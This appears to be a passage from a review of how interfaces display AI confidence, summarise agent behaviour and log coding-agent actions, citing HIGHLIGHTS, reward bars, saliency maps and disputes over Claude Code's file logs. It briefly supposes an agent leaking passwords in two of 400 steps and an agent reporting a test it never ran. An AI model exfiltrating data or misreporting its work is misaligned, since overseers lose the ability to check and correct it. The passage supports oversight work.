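In all three experiments, people said the graph helped them understand the range of outputs better than the list did, even though they answered more questions correctly with the list in two of them. The first two comparisons leave out people who ran out of time with one of the displays, including 18 of the 44 in the second experiment. Most participants liked the idea of combining the graph and the list, and GROVE shows both.

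These experiments tested whether people could judge how much a model's answers varied, not whether the answers were true. Variety is desirable in ideas for a fantasy monster but a warning sign in answers about an application deadline, and answers that all give the same date can still be wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, a model asked to name a Greek god kept answering Zeus in slightly different words. A word-by-word comparison would exaggerate the uncertainty in those replies, whereas a reader would see at once that they agree.

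### When the displayed confidence is wrong

All these displays can mislead if the underlying figure is wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues had 126 people identify cities from photographs, first on their own and then again after seeing an AI's suggestion and its confidence. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time for everyone, but the confidence it displayed averaged 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group.

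| Average confidence displayed | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of adopting the AI's advice | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| People who correctly noticed the error | 28.6% | | 26.2% |

People rejected good advice when the AI's displayed confidence was too low and followed bad advice when it was too high. Both errors in the display reduced the benefit of having the AI by almost half. Yet the three groups reported similar trust in the AI, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the harm.

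In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their practice answers. About three quarters now recognised the error, and people followed the overconfident AI's bad advice less often. But they also lost trust in its predictions, which were as accurate as before, and rejected its good advice more often. Overall, the warning did not significantly improve results. Correcting the confidence figure would probably work better, because people who know only that it is too high still don't know what it should be.

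Overstated confidence may not always be harmful. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which overstating an AI's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. This could happen when people follow a good AI too rarely, as some did in the income experiment. But a confidence figure that a company inflates for this reason no longer shows how often the AI is right, and could mislead people who already rely on the AI enough.

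A company may also display wrong figures without meaning to. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that calibration may not carry over to specialised subjects and that model updates can change it. Figures that were accurate when the company tested them could therefore be wrong for the next version. Users might not notice for some time. In Li and colleagues' study, nearly three quarters of those who saw wrong figures without a warning failed to identify the error.

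## Summaries of what an agent does

A confidence figure describes one answer, but an agent may take hundreds of steps before it gives the user anything to judge. Suppose a coding agent takes 400 steps to repair a program, and two of those steps send passwords to an outside company. A user who looked at five steps chosen at random would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing either one. A user who read all 400 would see both, but few people would pay attention for that long. The interface therefore has to show a selection of steps, and what the user learns about the agent depends on how the designer sets up that selection.

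Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, argue that AI systems lack the key ability to give users an effective summary of the system's strategy and how it will behave under different conditions. Researchers have often tested such summaries on agents that play games, because the score gives an independent measure of how good each agent is.

### Choosing which moments to show

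*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) compares its summaries to the videos sports scouts make of a player's games, except that a summary should also include failures. The agents played Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pills in a maze and avoids ghosts. Eating a power pill lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time.

The agents had learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow. For each action a that is possible in state s, a trained agent estimates the total reward it will collect from then on, written Q(s, a). HIGHLIGHTS defines the importance of a state as the gap between the best and the worst of these estimates:

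I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A state is important if a wrong move there would cost a lot. The table works this out for three invented situations.

| Situation | Best action | Second best | Worst | Best − worst | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 52 | 51 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| Ghost close behind | 60 | 58 | 5 | 55 | 2 |
| Fork beside a power pill | 90 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

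With room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS would show the ghost and the fork and leave out the corridor. The algorithm builds its summary while the agent plays:

1. It runs the trained agent through the game (50 times in the experiments) and calculates the importance of each state.
2. It adds a state if the summary has a free place, or if the state is more important than the least important one already there, which it then replaces.
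3. It turns the state into a clip of 40 states, ten of them after the chosen one, so that viewers can see how the situation arose and what the agent did.
4. It waits for 50 states before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.

A summary can contain five clips of nearly the same ghost chase. To avoid this, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces only that one, which leaves room for less important moments of other kinds.

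The choice of formula also affects which situations count as important. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020), by Huber, Weitz and colleagues, used a version of the game with nine possible actions, some of which did the same thing. Agents rarely tried some actions, so the lowest estimates could be meaningless. The researchers therefore subtracted the second-best estimate from the best, instead of subtracting the worst. In the table, this formula makes the fork far more important than the ghost, because the agent has two good ways to escape the ghost.

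### What viewers concluded from the clips

Amir and Amir trained three agents for different lengths of time. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose which agent should play on their behalf, earning ten cents each time they chose the better one. Some summaries came from HIGHLIGHTS, some were random clips, and some were the first clips from the agent's play.

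The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early on, since viewers often called it risky. A user who watches only the first few minutes of a new agent's behavior sees the same kind of selection.

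In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again did better than random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which makes more varied summaries, helped most with the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. The odds of choosing correctly between them were about four times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version.

People weren't always more confident when they were more accurate. When the 40 people in the first experiment compared the medium agent with the best one, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

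HIGHLIGHTS can leave out dangers that the agent hasn't learned to recognise. The importance score uses the agent's own estimates, so if an agent hasn't learned that ghosts are deadly, it may give similar values to running towards one and running away. The state would then score close to zero, and the viewer might never see this weakness. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may not recognise the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

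Other researchers used different criteria for choosing what to show. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the moments HIGHLIGHTS picks tend to represent an agent's best performance. It adds criteria that help users see the agent's limitations as well, which would be useful to someone deciding when to supervise it. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two agents of very different ability can look alike if they behave similarly in the most important states. It proposes a method designed to show how two agents differ, which would be useful to someone choosing between them.

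### Explaining single decisions

A clip shows what an agent did but not why. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested two ways of explaining individual decisions. They showed an agent playing a simple strategy game to 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack something in one of four areas of the map.

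One display was a saliency map, which brightens the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. The researchers made theirs by changing one detail, such as whether an object was a friend or an enemy, and measuring how much the output changed. The other display was a set of reward bars. The agent learned a separate estimate for each of six kinds of reward and chose the action with the highest total:

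Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

For example, an attack might be worth 100 points for destroying an enemy fort and minus 30 for future damage to friendly ones. The bars show this trade-off, which isn't visible in the total of 70.

Participants saw the saliency map, the bars, both or neither. They predicted each attack before they saw it explained. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions. People who saw both displays scored significantly higher than people who saw neither. The bars had a clear benefit across the groups, but the benefit of the saliency maps was not quite significant.

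The bars also revealed a flaw that was hard to see in the agent's behaviour. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked friendly forts at random. Its estimates still included the penalty for doing so, even though it now attacked friends only when it had no other choice. Eight people noticed that the agent overestimated this risk, and all eight had seen the bars.

Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. Accuracy depended mostly on the decision, and no group improved during the session. When the agent did something counterintuitive, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend, every group did no better than guessing. On three other decisions, people with both displays predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. Someone without displays could correctly guess that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while people with both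 displays tried to take everything into account. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### Good clips and good explanations

Anderson and colleagues chose the 14 decisions themselves. Huber and colleagues tested how much such a choice matters by varying the clips as well as the explanation. They trained one Pac-Man agent with the game's normal rewards, one with rewards only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught. Each of 133 people saw clips of either randomly sampled or important moments, and half of each group saw the clips with a green saliency map. The participants judged which agent in each pair played better and which objects mattered most to each agent's strategy.

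| What people saw | Chose the better agent | Score for picking out objects | Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 54% | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random moments with saliency map | 65% | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| Important moments | 70% | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| Important moments with saliency map | 71% | 2.55 | 3.52 |

Showing important moments helped more than adding a saliency map. People who saw random moments without a map did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Adding the map made no statistically significant difference, though people who saw important moments described the agents' strategies somewhat better when they also had the map.

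Most participants didn't mention the green areas when they explained their answers. One wondered whether an AI that "looked" around more was better than one that focused on a small area. A highlighted dog is a fairly obvious reason for an image classifier to choose the label "dog", but in a game the viewer also has to work out how attention to a ghost affects the agent's later moves. Huber and colleagues also scrambled the network one layer at a time and found that the maps depended too little on its last layers, so a map could look much the same whichever action it was meant to explain.

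Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps for game agents and found that the explanations they drew from the maps were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, which researchers can test by changing the game.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. They asked 127 people about agents driving on a motorway, and 159 about agents playing Pac-Man, to see whether they could tell what each agent gave more weight to, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. The bars improved accuracy in both experiments, while showing important moments helped only in Pac-Man. Combining the two was no better overall than showing the bars with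 random moments.

The task favoured the bars because they showed the rewards that participants had to compare, and the researchers say the bars may have suited the task too well. In the Pac-Man experiment, participants answered more accurately with the bars than with videos of important moments, but they were about equally satisfied with both.

### Operators and detail on request

Viewers in these experiments only had to understand an agent, but operators also have to decide whether to follow its advice. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct several unmanned vehicles while an agent recommended two plans for each mission. Everyone used three versions of the display. The first showed the basic plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third added expected outcomes and their uncertainty.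 In three of every eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intentions made the agent's recommendation wrong.

Operators performed better and trusted the agent more as the display showed more information. Their workload and response times did not rise, although earlier research had found that such gains increased both. The third version added expected outcomes and uncertainty together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. An important difference from Anderson and colleagues' game is that operators compared two plans, while the players had to combine several maps and sets of bars to predict one move.

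In *Progressive Disclosure* (2019), Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker recommend starting with simplified feedback that hides possible errors, then offering more detail when people ask for it. They base this on two studies of a system that estimated people's mood from their writing. People expected a version with continuous, detailed feedback to work better, but changed their minds after using it. The feedback distracted them and undermined the simple rules they had formed about how the system worked.

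Hiding errors may help people get started, but it is risky when an agent can delete files or spend money. People open a folded panel when they suspect a problem, and a panel that hides errors gives them less reason to suspect one. Showing details only on request works best if the first line shows when something is wrong.

### Coding agents that stopped naming files

Agents built on language models usually offer several summaries of their work, such as a plan before they start, a log of their actions and a report at the end. The log consists largely of tool calls, which are commands the model generates for the surrounding software to run, such as reading a file. Interfaces often collapse these calls into a single line.

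The model writes the plan and the final report, so either can differ from what the agent did. A log of tool calls is better evidence because the software that runs them can record each one as it happens. For example, a programmer who thought the agent couldn't open files listed in .gitignore can see the mistake at once if the log shows that it opened one. The log doesn't show why the agent opened the file or whether its contents affected the result.

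HIGHLIGHTS can't choose which of these entries to show, because a language model doesn't normally estimate the value of every action it could have taken. Designers need other rules, and users may disagree with those rules. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to list each file it read by name, with the number of lines read. In early 2026, version 2.1.20 replaced the list with a count of the files (Sawers, 2026, *Claude Code hid file-access data*).

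Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the aim was to reduce cognitive overload, and that users could still see the details in a "verbose mode". Some users replied that this mode showed far too much. One wanted to know what Claude was reading "in the first 3 seconds", so they could stop it if it was looking in the wrong part of the code. Another said that seeing the file names had let them interrupt and add context, which saved thousands of tokens. A developer who uses a screen reader objected that they could not glance at spoken text, so with a collapsed list they had no idea what the agent was doing.

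Cherny (bcherny) wrote on the forum Hacker News that Anthropic had repurposed verbose mode to show the file names again and moved the remaining detail behind a keyboard shortcut. Another developer built claude-devtools, which reconstructs file reads, edits and searches from the logs that Claude Code stores on the user's computer.

Both sides had a reasonable case. A long list can hide the one entry that matters, as the full display did for some of Anderson and colleagues' participants. But "Read 3 files" looks the same whether the agent has opened three harmless settings files or a list of passwords, and a programmer would want to respond differently to each. By Degani and Heymann's criterion, the display should distinguish the two cases. Listing the three file names on one line would have done this without showing the files' contents.

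The dispute shows what some users wanted, but not how many wanted it or whether the file names helped them catch mistakes. Close observation seems to have been useful at first. In an interview with Willison, Claude Code's head of product recalled reading every permission prompt in the first version extremely carefully, and often refusing the request and asking whether Claude had checked a particular file. A person can ask that only if the interface shows which files the agent has checked.

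File names can also disappear by accident. A user of Cursor, another coding agent, reported in January 2026 that its log no longer named the files it had read (*In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*). Someone who replied confirmed that the log showed only the word "Read" once a read had finished.

### Which model is answering

A product may also change the model or its settings during a task. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes two kinds of restriction that Anthropic placed on Claude Fable 5 at its release in June 2026. For some requests about cybersecurity and biology, the product switched to a less powerful model and displayed a notice. For requests about developing frontier AI, such as building the systems used to train large models, it made Claude's answers less effective without telling the user.

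Anthropic had disclosed the hidden restriction in a 319-page document. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. But a researcher who encountered it could not tell a weakened answer from an ordinary failure, and might spend days rewriting a prompt that had nothing wrong with it.

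Anthropic had argued that the restriction avoided helping those most willing to break its terms. A visible notice can help such people find wording that avoids the restriction, but it also lets honest users know to try another tool. After strong criticism from researchers and developers, Anthropic said within a day or so of the release that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these restrictions visible too.

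Less dramatic changes can be just as hard to recognise. In early 2026, Claude Code users reported worse results after several changes, including one to how much reasoning the model did by default. Anthropic later explained that each change had affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, the company also had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. With a dated notice of each change, users could have tested for specific causes, for example by raising the reasoning setting and repeating a task.

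A notice has to be correct as well as visible. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code 2.1.75 list a fix for a header that kept displaying the old model's name after the user had switched to another. Before the fix, anyone comparing two models could have credited one with the other's work.

### Visible effort

A progress display can please people without telling them anything useful. In *The Labor Illusion*, Ryan Buell and Michael Norton (2011) ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People sometimes preferred a site that showed signs of effort while they waited to one that gave identical results immediately. The apparent effort made them feel that the site had worked on their behalf, and they valued its service more.

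An agent's log shows real work, but a user who watches 60 web searches scroll past may value the final report more even if all 60 missed the document that mattered. The number of searches measures effort, and the user would need to see the search terms or results to notice that the document was missing.

A line in a progress display is informative only if it depends on what the agent does. "Working on your request" is uninformative because it appears whatever the agent does. "Reading payroll.csv" is useful to a user who knows whether the task requires that file and can still stop the agent.

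How much users learn from a line also depends on what they already expect. Sreedharan and colleagues treat explanation as reconciling a user's mental model with the system's actual goals and abilities. A log built on this idea would put surprises first. The programmer who believes that the agent can't read ignored files learns more from one line about such a file than from 50 lines about expected ones. Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, which selects moments by the agent's estimates, this log would rely on the user's beliefs, which the software would have to guess.

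An experiment could separate the value of a log's content from the appeal of visible effort by using a placebo, like the empty explanations in Eiband and colleagues' diet app. Some people would watch an agent with its real log, and others would see generic lines appearing at the same speed. In some runs the agent would open the wrong folder or report a test it had never run. The researchers would record how often people caught these errors and how often they stopped an agent that was working properly.
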